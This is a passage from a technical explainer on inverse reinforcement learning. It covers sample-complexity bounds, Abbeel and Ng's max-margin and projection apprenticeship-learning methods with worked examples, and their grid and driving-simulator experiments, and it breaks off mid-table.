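To turn the permitted error into an amount of data, Komanduru and Honorio assume that every state is reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. With N states and k actions, the recovered reward makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples m satisfies

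m ≥ [64/(αβ²)] · [((N − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · ln(4Nk/δ).

The middle factor appears because errors in the transition probabilities build up over the expert's future. The factor 1/β² appears because the error in an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the expert's narrowest gap quadruples the data needed. As β approaches 0, the problem approaches the boundary case and the bound goes to infinity.

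These samples are observations of how the world responds to actions and are not demonstrations. The analysis assumes the observer already knows the expert's policy in every state. It also requires data on the actions the expert rejects, which a record of the expert's behaviour does not contain.

In the published version, Komanduru and Honorio replaced N in the middle factor with d, the largest number of states any one action can lead to. On a grid of 256 squares where each action leads to at most five, with γ = 0.9, this makes the bound about 2,500 times smaller. However, a large sparse world cannot satisfy the assumption about α, because k actions that each lead to at most d states can reach at most kd states in one step. The better bound is therefore useful mainly when the observer can start from any state, a case the paper treats separately.

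In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) showed that no method can avoid the 1/β² in the worst case. They constructed a family of worlds with the same expert policy, in which a reward that works in one world fails in all the others. Finding a working reward therefore identifies the world, and Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how reliably any method can do that from a small sample. Below a sample size of order log N/(N²β²), every method fails at least half the time in this family. At the largest β that the construction allows, this sample size is of order N log N.

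The two bounds depend on β in the same way but otherwise differ greatly. For a test problem with seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples. The upper bound is about 1.4 billion for 95 per cent confidence, even with the most favourable α, 1/7. The theory is therefore a much better guide to how the difficulty scales than to how much data a particular problem needs.

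### Comparison with the linear programme of 2000

Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programmes on randomly generated problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. Both programmes received the same estimated transition probabilities. A trial counted as a success only if the recovered reward made the expert's action optimal in every state under the true probabilities.

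The new programme reached 100 per cent success soon after the sample passed the size calculated as sufficient, while the 2000 programme did much worse. The published version added three later methods to the seven-state comparison, and these also did worse than the new programme. In the 2021 experiments, every method succeeded less than half the time when the sample was near or below the lower bound.

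A likely reason for the difference is that Ng and Russell's programme maximises the sum of the gaps and only requires each one to be at least zero. It can leave a gap of exactly zero in one state if that increases the sum, and a tiny estimation error can then make the expert's action suboptimal there. The new programme requires a gap of at least 1 everywhere.

The test favours the new programme, which was designed for this all-or-nothing criterion. One rival method aims to match the expert's value, which it can do without reproducing every action. The discount factor of 0.1 also makes the problems easy, because the expert hardly looks beyond the next step. Raising it to 0.9 in the seven-state problem would make the upper bound about 100,000 times larger.

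### Continuous states

When states are continuous, there are infinitely many gaps to constrain. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, adapted the programme to states that are numbers between −1 and 1. They wrote the transition probabilities as sums of standard curves, such as sines and cosines, and kept the first b terms. The programme then finds the smallest reward whose gaps are at least 1 at a finite set of states, chosen so that every state is within a distance c of one of them.

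Ng and Russell's second algorithm also checks only a sample of states, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the states in between. Dexter and colleagues provide a guarantee by assuming that the dynamics are smooth. If the gap for a reward of size 1 changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, it can fall by at most cρ between a checkpoint and a state within distance c of it. This leaves a usable margin of β − cρ, and the number of samples grows as b² log b/(β − cρ)². In tests on random problems, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the sample size, consistent with the theorem. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, unless the state splits into parts that move independently.

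### Linear rewards in large state spaces

When every state has its own reward, the dynamics and the expert's policy determine whether a separating hyperplane exists. With a linear reward, it also depends on the choice of features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this in linear Markov decision processes, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s, a) of the state and action.

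Suppose the task lasts a fixed number of steps. At the last step only the immediate reward w·φ(s, a) counts, so the expert's choice is optimal when

w·[φ(s, expert's action) − φ(s, a)] ≥ 0

for every state it may be in and every action it rejects. The differences in brackets play the same role as the points F_ai. If no hyperplane through the origin has them all on one side, the only solution is w = 0. With nothing to gain at the last step, the same reasoning applies to the step before it, and so on back to the start. If no step has a separating hyperplane, the zero reward is the only consistent one.

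Lazzati and colleagues instead pool the features of all the expert's actions in one set and those of all the rejected actions in another, then look for a hyperplane between the sets. This condition is too strict, because actions only need to be compared within each state. Suppose there is one feature, and the expert chooses 1 over 0 in one state and 3 over 2 in another. The weight w = 1 explains both choices, even though no threshold separates {1, 3} from {0, 2}.

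The result is also weaker in a fully linear Markov decision process than in one where only the reward is linear. The transition probabilities of each action sum to 1, so features that express them linearly can also express a constant reward, which always fits.

One of their examples has two states, two actions and a single step, and the expert always takes a1. If the only feature equals 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 in both states, every positive weight explains the expert's behavior. If those values are swapped in one state, the feature differences between a1 and a2 are 1 and −1, and only w = 0 explains the same behavior.

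Changing the expert's action in one state can have the same effect as changing the features. Suppose the only feature is 1 for action a1 and 0 for action a2 in every state. An expert who always takes a1 is consistent with any positive weight, but one who takes a2 in just one state is consistent only with a weight of zero. An observer who does not know the policy has to find that state to tell the two experts apart. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that learning the feasible reward set takes a number of expert observations proportional to the number of states. The earlier sample bounds avoid this requirement because they assume a known policy. Under that assumption, Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm for which the amount of data required depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

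For unknown policies, they replaced the yes-or-no test of consistency with a measure of how much value the expert's policy loses relative to the best policy under a given reward. If the million states are equally likely starting points and w = 1, the expert with one odd action loses only a millionth of a point, so the observer can estimate the loss well without finding the odd state. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) later extended the measure to suboptimal experts and, for small state spaces, to datasets that the learner cannot add to.

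Different rewards can score equally well on this measure, which gives no way to choose between them. In an example from the 2024 paper, an expert who likes muffins slightly more than cake, and hates the soup, always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup gives a loss of 0.01. So does a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup, because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how she ranks the other two.

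## How does Abbeel and Ng's algorithm separate the expert from the learner?

Ng and Russell's third algorithm maximises the sum of the expert's leads over its competitors and has no firm stopping rule. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm keeps the same loop but looks for the reward that makes the expert's smallest lead as large as possible, and it stops when even that reward leaves the smallest lead close to zero.

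### The steps

The inputs are the same as for Ng and Russell's third algorithm, plus a tolerance ε that the user sets.

1. Choose any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations µ₀, exactly or by averaging over simulated trajectories.
2. Among all weight vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, find the one that maximises the expert's smallest lead, w·µ_E − w·µⱼ, over the policies found so far. Call this smallest lead t.
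3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the list and return to step 2.

Here ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the expert's true weights add up to at most 1. Such a vector also has length at most 1, so the true weights are always among the candidates in step 2.

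Each weight vector w stops separating the expert from the learner's policies by the end of its round, because the policy from step 4 is optimal for w and so scores at least as much as the expert under w. Any reward that still separates the expert from the whole list must be a different one. The margin t never rises between rounds, because each round adds a policy to the list and removes none.

### Two runs on four policies

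Suppose there are two features and the learner can choose between four policies. With γ = 0.9, a coordinate of 4 means having the feature about 40 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Feature expectations | Value under the true weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (4, 0) | 2.4 |
| C (the expert's) | (3, 2) | 2.6 |
| D | (0, 3) | 1.2 |

The expert follows C, the best policy under the true weights. The algorithm receives the point (3, 2) but not the weights.

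Let the first policy be D. With only one competitor, the expert's lead is largest when w points from the competitor to the expert. The difference C − D is (3, −1), which has length √10, so the first reward is (3, −1)/√10 and the margin is √10, or about 3.16. This reward penalises the second feature only because D has more of it than the expert does. B has none of the second feature and a lot of the first, so B is the best policy under this reward and the expert is not optimal. This could happen because the search in step 2 compared the expert only with D.

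In the second round the competitors are D and B. The expert leads D by 3w₁ − w₂ and B by −w₁ + 2w₂. The smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, which requires 4w₁ = 3w₂. The vector of length 1 that satisfies this is (0.6, 0.8), and both leads are then 1. C is the best policy under this reward, so the learner finds it and adds it to the competitors. C has the same point as the expert, so no reward can put the expert ahead of it, and the margin drops to 0.

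A run that starts from A is shorter because the learner finds C at once, as the best policy under the first reward, (3, 2)/√13.

| Start | Round | Weights | Margin | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | (3, −1)/√10 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.79 | 2.21 | −0.95 |
| D | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| A | 1 | (3, 2)/√13 | 3.61 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.61 | 1.66 |

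Both runs end with the expert's policy, but their last separating rewards differ. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) also found, on a 16 × 16 grid, that the recovered reward varied with the random first policy.

### A support vector machine with one positive point

Step 2 is an optimisation problem with one extra variable, t:

maximise t subject to w·µ_E ≥ w·µⱼ + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

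The limit on the length of w confines it to a ball instead of a box with flat sides. Abbeel and Ng note that this makes the problem a quadratic programme, which a linear programming solver cannot handle. They add that any support vector machine solver can solve it if the user labels the expert's point +1 and every policy found so far −1.

The usual form of a support vector machine looks for the shortest vector v, with an offset b, such that v·µ_E + b ≥ 1 and v·µⱼ + b ≤ −1 for every j. Three steps connect this to step 2:

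1. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives v·(µ_E − µⱼ) ≥ 2 for every j, so the expert leads every competitor by at least 2.
2. Any v with such leads also meets the two original conditions. Because there is only one positive point, b can take the value 1 − v·µ_E, which gives the expert a score of exactly 1 and every competitor a score of −1 or less. The offset therefore places no restriction on v.
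3. Dividing v by its length gives a vector of length 1 whose smallest lead is at least 2/‖v‖₂. The shortest v therefore gives the largest smallest lead.

In the second round of the run from D, the solver would return v = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −5.8. C then scores 1, while B and D score −1. Dividing v by its length, 2, gives the reward (0.6, 0.8). The margin is the gap between the scores divided by the same length, 2/2 = 1.

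The two problems differ only when no separating hyperplane exists. In that case, this form of the support vector machine has no solution, but step 2 still has one, with t = 0. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that this solution may be the trivial w = 0.

### Why the margin is a distance

The margin also measures how far the learner still is from the expert. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) explains that finding the widest margin between two separable sets of points is equivalent to finding the closest points of their convex hulls. In Abbeel and Ng's problem, one hull is the single point µ_E, so the margin t equals the distance from µ_E to the convex hull of the policies found so far.

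To see why, let m be the point of that hull nearest to µ_E, and let d be the distance between them.

- **The margin cannot exceed d.** The point m is a weighted average of the points found, so the expert's lead over m is the same weighted average of its leads over the individual policies. The smallest lead can't be larger than an average of the leads. And the lead over m is w·(µ_E − m), which is at most d when w has length 1 or less.
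- **Some w achieves d.** Take w = (µ_E − m)/d, the vector of length 1 that points from m to the expert. Its lead over m is exactly d. Suppose its lead over some policy j were smaller than d. Then µⱼ would lie on the expert's side of the plane through m perpendicular to w, and a short step from m towards µⱼ would stay inside the hull while coming closer to µ_E. But m is already the nearest point, so there can be no such policy.

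In the second round from D, the hull is the line segment between B and D. Its nearest point to C is (2.4, 1.2), which is 0.6B + 0.4D. The difference between C and that point is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the reward weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the margin is 1. The hyperplane crosses the segment from (2.4, 1.2) to C at its midpoint, (2.7, 1.6).

Points inside the hull correspond to mixture policies, which pick one policy at random at the start and then stick with it. For example, picking B with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4 gives feature expectations of (2.4, 1.2). An agent that switched between B and D at every step would visit different states, so its feature expectations could be different. When the algorithm stops with t ≤ ε, some mixture of the policies on the list therefore has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

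Abbeel and Ng find the mixture's probabilities with a second quadratic programme, which minimises the distance between µ_E and a weighted average of the points. A support vector machine solver can provide these probabilities without the second programme. In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges express the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane as half the difference between a weighted average of the positive points and one of the negative points. When the expert is the only positive point, the weights on the negative points are the mixture's probabilities, here 0.6 and 0.4. Policies that aren't support vectors get probability 0. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough, however many rounds the algorithm took.

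A mixture can be odd to deploy, because someone riding with the 60–40 mixture would get B on some trips and D on others, but never a trip like the average of the two. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, describe a way to turn the mixture into a single policy. In each state, the new policy chooses each action as often as the mixture does, with visits weighted by the discount. It has the same feature expectations, but it chooses an action at random at every step instead of choosing a policy at random once per trip. Alternatively, a person can look through the list of policies and choose one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving simulator after 30 rounds. At least one policy on the final list must come within ε of the expert's value under the true weights, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one.

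### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic programming. They call the original the max-margin method and this one the projection method. Instead of searching the whole hull for its nearest point, it keeps one running point, µ̄, which starts at µ₀. Each round works as follows:

1. Set w = µ_E − µ̄ and t = ‖w‖₂, and stop if t ≤ ε.
2. Train a policy that is optimal for w, and compute its feature expectations µ.
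3. Move µ̄ to the point nearest to µ_E on the line through µ̄ and µ. The new point is µ̄ + α(µ − µ̄), where α = (µ − µ̄)·(µ_E − µ̄)/‖µ − µ̄‖₂².

Only the direction of w matters here, so there is no need to scale it to length 1.

Starting from D, the first reward is (3, −1) and the learner finds B. Then α = (4, −3)·(3, −1)/25 = 0.6, so µ̄ moves to (2.4, 1.2). The next reward is (0.6, 0.8), the learner finds C, and the distance falls to 0. These steps match the max-margin run because the hull of two policies is a line segment, on which both methods find the same nearest point. Once the list has three policies, the methods can find different points.

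Suppose instead that the expert picks B half the time, D a third of the time and A a sixth of the time, so its feature expectations are (2, 1). Only a zero reward makes this expert optimal, but Abbeel and Ng do not require an optimal expert. Starting from D, both methods train B and then A. The triangle formed by D, B and A contains (2, 1), so the max-margin method stops with a mixture that matches the expert exactly. The projection method searches only along the line from its running point, (2.24, 1.32), to A. It gets within 0.15 of the expert, then trains B again and gets within 0.08, and it continues to zigzag towards the expert.

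Zahavy and colleagues identified the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a convex function over a convex set. The function here is ½‖x − µ_E‖₂², and the set is the convex hull of the feature expectations of all policies. At a point x, the function falls fastest in the direction µ_E − x. Frank–Wolfe finds the point of the set furthest in that direction, then moves part of the way towards it. Finding that point is equivalent to finding an optimal policy for the weights µ_E − x, so reinforcement learning can do it without listing the policies. Listing them would be infeasible even for a 128 × 128 grid with four actions, which has 4^16,384 deterministic policies. Zahavy and colleagues find the method's name somewhat ironic, because its advantage is that it avoids projecting onto the full convex hull.

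The connection also led to a remedy for the zigzagging, the "away step", which takes probability off a policy already in the mixture instead of adding more of a new one. In the example with the expert at (2, 1), the mixture has too much of D when the distance is 0.15. An away step that removes some of it reduces the distance to 0.04, while the ordinary step reduces it to 0.08. Zahavy and colleagues proved that away steps make the distance shrink geometrically. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs, the version with away steps got closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

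The simpler projection method loses little in practice. Abbeel and Ng compared it with the max-margin method on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and the expert's feature expectations were known exactly. Over 30 rounds, averaged across 40 runs, the two methods approached the expert at similar rates, and the projection method did slightly better. The max-margin method always picks the point in its current hull nearest the expert, but that does not guarantee that the next policy it trains will be the most useful one.

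### Separation as a training signal

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes the same hyperplane as an ordinary classifier but uses it to train the learner. The weights that separate the expert from the learner's policies become the reward for the next policy, and training on that reward produces a policy that the hyperplane no longer separates from the expert. In ordinary classification, the points are fixed, the user wants a wide margin, and the hyperplane is kept to label new points. Here, a wide margin is a sign that the learner does not yet match the expert, and the algorithm succeeds when no reward separates them. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, similarly describe the algorithm as stopping when no cost function makes the expert perform much better than the policies already found.

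This affects which reward, if any, a user should take from the algorithm. In the run from D, once C is on the list, the largest possible margin is 0. This margin is achieved by every weight vector under which C does at least as well as B and D, including w = 0. Abbeel and Ng's version returns only the list of policies. The version in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook also returns the weights from the final round, when the margin fell to ε or below, so in this example it could return the zero reward after a perfectly successful run. The weights (0.6, 0.8) come from the round before.

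Sampling error can also keep the margin from ever reaching ε, because an average over a limited number of demonstrations may be a point that no policy can attain. If the estimate of the expert's point were (3.1, 2.1) instead of (3, 2), the nearest attainable point would still be C, at a distance of 0.14. The separating reward would be proportional to (1, 1), the direction of the sampling error, and the best policy under it would again be C, so with ε = 0.1 the loop would never end. For the projection method, Zahavy and colleagues add that α must stay between 0 and 1 in such cases, because otherwise the running point would no longer correspond to a mixture of policies.

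Solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward may be wasteful if that reward only trains the learner for one round. Ho and colleagues find the weights that separate the current policy furthest from the expert, improve the policy a little under those weights, then compute new weights, without keeping a list of old policies. The expert's largest possible lead over a single policy is the distance between their feature expectations, so each small step aims to reduce that distance. They used this approach to train neural networks on control problems with more than 600 continuous observations. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) drops the separating reward and adjusts the policy directly to match its expected features to the expert's.

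## How well does the learner end up behaving?

When Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on its list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. That distance limits how much the learner's reward can differ from the expert's under the expert's true weights, even though those weights are unknown.

### From matching features to matching value

Let π be the learner's policy and w any weight vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1, written ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. The argument takes three steps:

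1. Both values are linear in the feature expectations, so the difference between them is |w·(µ(π) − µ_E)|.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, ‖w‖₂ · ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖₂.
3. The second length is at most ε. The first is at most 1, because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of its absolute values.

The two policies therefore differ in value by at most ε. This bound holds for every linear reward of the permitted size, including the true one, because the argument does not depend on the particular w. If the expert is optimal under the true reward, the learner is within ε of optimal.

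*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightened step 2. The worst permitted reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, so the largest possible loss equals that mismatch. If each of 64 features is off by 0.01, the distance between the points is 0.08, but no permitted reward makes the loss greater than 0.01.

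Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the bound holds in both directions, so the learner's performance will be close to the expert's even when the expert is bad. They ran the projection method in a driving simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Both the expert and the learner had 2.23 collisions per second.

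### Choosing a policy from the list

The max-margin method stops only when no permitted w puts the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on its list. So for each permitted w, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert or beats it, but it may be a different policy for each w.

In the earlier example with an expert at (2, 1), the list contained A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and D at (0, 3). Their values depend heavily on the true weights:

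| True weights | Expert | A | B | D | Closest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A person who tests the policies and picks one may get a learner that does better than the expert, as B does in the top row. They may also pick one that does worse. If the true weights are (0, 1), for example, B gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

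The closest mixture requires no judgement, and its value stays within ε of the expert's under every permitted reward, but this also means it can never beat the expert by more than ε. Converting the mixture into a single policy does not weaken the guarantee, because Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that the two have the same value.

### How many rounds the algorithm needs

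All this assumes that the algorithm stops. Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 states that both versions do, after a number of rounds of order

[k/((1 − γ)²ε²)] · log[k/((1 − γ)ε)].

The proof shows that the distance to the expert shrinks by at least a certain factor each round. Let µ̄ be the current closest point, d its distance from µ_E, and µ the point of the newly trained policy.

1. The new policy is optimal for the weights µ_E − µ̄, so it scores at least as much as the expert under them. Geometrically, µ lies on or beyond the plane through µ_E that is perpendicular to the line from µ̄.
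2. In the least helpful case, µ lies exactly on that plane. The points µ̄, µ_E and µ then form a right triangle with the right angle at µ_E. One short side has length d, and the other has length D, the distance from µ_E to µ.
3. The algorithm can move to any point on the long side, since every such point is a mixture. The one nearest to µ_E is at a distance of dD/√(d² + D²).
4. Each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ). The new distance is therefore at most d · √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²d²).

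The max-margin method searches the whole hull, which includes the long side of the triangle, so the same limit applies to it. (The printed lemma has k where √k belongs, but the final formula in the proof uses √k.)

d is greater than ε until the algorithm stops, so each round multiplies the distance by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). With k = 2 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 0.999975. The distance starts at no more than √2/0.1, or 14.1, and at that rate would take about 198,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. Abbeel and Ng ran about 30 rounds in their experiments.

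One reason for the difference is that the proof assumes the new policy is always as far from the expert as the features allow. In the earlier run from D, the first round reduced the distance from 3.16 to 1, but step 4 guarantees only a fall to 3.09. Another reason is that the proof counts each earlier round as making only as much progress as the slow final round. This is easy to avoid, because step 4 implies that 1/d² grows by at least (1 − γ)²/k in each round. So k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds are enough, which is 20,000 in the example.

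Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm differently, by applying a known result about the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Their constants give about 80,000 rounds for the same numbers. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues add that the max-margin method has a better theoretical convergence rate than the projection method, because it corresponds to a Frank–Wolfe variant that rebalances all the earlier policies in each round. They write that the 2004 experiments also showed this advantage, but the projection method was slightly ahead in the grid comparison.

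### How many demonstrations the expert must give

Theorem 1 treats µ_E as known. In practice, an observer has only µ̂_E, an average over m recorded demonstrations. Theorem 2 gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ [2k/(ε(1 − γ))²] · ln(2k/δ).

The proof divides the permitted error ε into two halves, one for sampling and one for the algorithm:

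1. After multiplication by 1 − γ, each demonstration gives a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, states that the mean of m such numbers misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m).
2. The chance that any of the k features misses by more than τ is at most k times as large.
3. Setting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the whole point µ̂_E within ε/2 of µ_E. Making the chance of failure at most δ then gives the formula for m.
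4. The algorithm runs on µ̂_E until its distance is at most ε/2. By the triangle inequality, the learner is then within ε of µ_E.

For the same example, with δ = 0.05, this comes to about 175,000 demonstrations. Because the algorithm now has to reach 0.05 instead of 0.1, the number of rounds in Theorem 1 also rises, from 198,000 to about 903,000.

The proof in the conference paper covers only estimates that some mixture of policies can match exactly. For estimates just outside that set, Abbeel and Ng refer to a longer proof that the algorithm converges to a small ball around the estimate.

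Syed and Schapire derived a sample bound without the factor k for their own algorithm, which is faster and treats the problem as a game. They believe the same analysis applies to the projection method. The factor k disappears because only the largest error in any single feature matters when ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, which is also why Brown and Niekum's bound is tighter. In the example, this halves the number of samples required to about 88,000.

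The theorems are more useful for showing how the numbers scale. Neither bound depends on the number of states, so a highway with billions of traffic situations needs no more demonstrations than a small grid with the same number of features. Both bounds depend on ε and γ only through ε(1 − γ), the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible loss. In the example this fraction is 1 per cent, and halving it quadruples the number of demonstrations required.

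### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on having the right features. If the true reward is only approximately linear, with R(s) equal to w·φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most η, the learner's performance degrades gradually as η grows. The remainder changes any policy's value by at most η/(1 − γ), so it can add at most 2η/(1 − γ) to the difference between the learner and the expert. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, it can add up to 0.2, which is twice the tolerance in the example. If the features miss something the expert cares about a lot, like the scenery in the earlier example, η is large and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

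The theorems also assume that the learner can find an optimal policy for any reward. A planner that always gets within some fixed amount of the optimum adds roughly that amount to the error. Cutting recordings short also adds to the error, according to Syed and Schapire. With γ = 0.9, stopping each recording after 44 steps changes each feature total by at most 0.1.

Accurate planning can be slow. Syed and colleagues timed the game-playing algorithm on grids similar to Abbeel and Ng's, using value iteration, a standard planning method. The algorithm took about 7 minutes to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value on a 128 × 128 grid and 31 minutes on a 256 × 256 grid.

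Finally, the learner needs its own feature expectations. Zahavy and colleagues proved that a version of the projection method still works when the learner estimates them from simulated trajectories. In their theorem, the number of simulations per round grows with the square of the round number.

### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested how many demonstrations the learner needs, using the same 128 × 128 grid as in their comparison of the two methods. About a tenth of the grid's 64 regions carry a reward. The agent moves in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of its actions fail and move it at random. The discount factor is 0.99, and the expert follows an optimal policy from random starting squares.

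They varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared the learner with three simpler methods:

- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any square where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere.
- A second method chooses actions at random in each region, as often as the expert chose them there.
- A third always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region.

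The learner needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than the other methods. Theorem 2 would require about 10 million demonstrations for a permitted loss of 1 per cent of the maximum. The mimic needs demonstrations that cover most of the 16,384 squares before it can act well, whereas the learner has to estimate only 64 numbers. The two region-based methods did better than the mimic with few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level, because a good route often requires different actions in different parts of a region.

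In another version, Abbeel and Ng told the learner which regions carried a reward but not how large each reward was, and it needed even fewer demonstrations. Theorem 2 predicts this effect, since reducing the features from 64 to about 6 makes its bound on the number of demonstrations needed roughly 15 times smaller.

The comparison favours the learner in two ways. Its planner used the grid's transition probabilities, which the simpler methods did not. Abbeel and Ng also scored the learner by the best policy on its list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A person choosing from the list by eye might pick a worse policy.

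### The driving simulator

The second experiment used human demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a car travels down a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side, but it cannot slow down, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Of the 15 features, five describe the car's position across the road and ten describe the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

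One of the two researchers demonstrated five styles, driving for two minutes in each:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: drive in the right lane, but go off the road to avoid hitting cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and crash into whatever is there.

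For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and then a person looked through the policies and selected one. This table gives the percentage of time for which each feature was present, with the expert's figure first and the learner's second:

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
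| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every style. They also published the reward weights that produced each selected policy, although the theory guarantees nothing about those weights.

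The largest mismatch in the table is in the nasty style, where the learner spent 14.7 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the expert. That would be a substantial loss if the reward depended only on time in the middle lane, but the expert's stated aim was to hit cars, and the learner spent 14 per cent more time in collisions than the expert.

Theorem 2 cannot explain why this worked. For one demonstration and 15 features, its error bound is about 14 times the largest possible loss. Two minutes of driving include many encounters with other cars, so a recording that long probably contains much more information than the theorem assumes for a single demonstration. The experiment also had no true reward, so nobody could measure how much value the learner lost. The evidence is the table and the researchers' impression of the driving.

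Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, later inferred the trade-offs between different driving objectives from a few demonstrations and used them to steer a real robotic car around a parking lot.

### Bounding the loss from a few demonstrations

Someone about to deploy a learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and wants to know how bad this particular policy could be. Brown and Niekum compared two ways to answer that question on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. The projection method produced the policy in both cases.

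The first way solves Syed and Schapire's sample formula for the error instead of the number of demonstrations. The second, Brown and Niekum's own method, uses Bayesian inference. It draws many reward functions at random, favouring those under which the expert's recorded actions look better than the alternatives. It then computes the policy's loss under each reward and reports a value that, with 95 per cent confidence, is above the 95th percentile of those losses.

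| Demonstrations | Bound from the sample formula | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142.59 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 63.77 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 47.53 | 0.13 |
| 23,146 | 0.94 | – |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the formula gives no useful bound until there are about 200 demonstrations. It needs 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound that the Bayesian method gives with one. The true loss was below the Bayesian bound in 98 per cent of trials. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar result on a 5 × 5 grid with four features, where the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

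The Bayesian bound is tighter because it assumes a model of how reliably the expert picks good actions, and the user has to set that reliability. When Brown and Niekum made the expert act at random 20 per cent of the time but set the method to assume near-perfect choices, the bound was often below the true loss. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers every permitted reward, however implausible, so it needs no such model.

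That caution can mislead a user who has to choose between policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided other cars and stayed on the road. They then evaluated three policies against it:

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature mismatch | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
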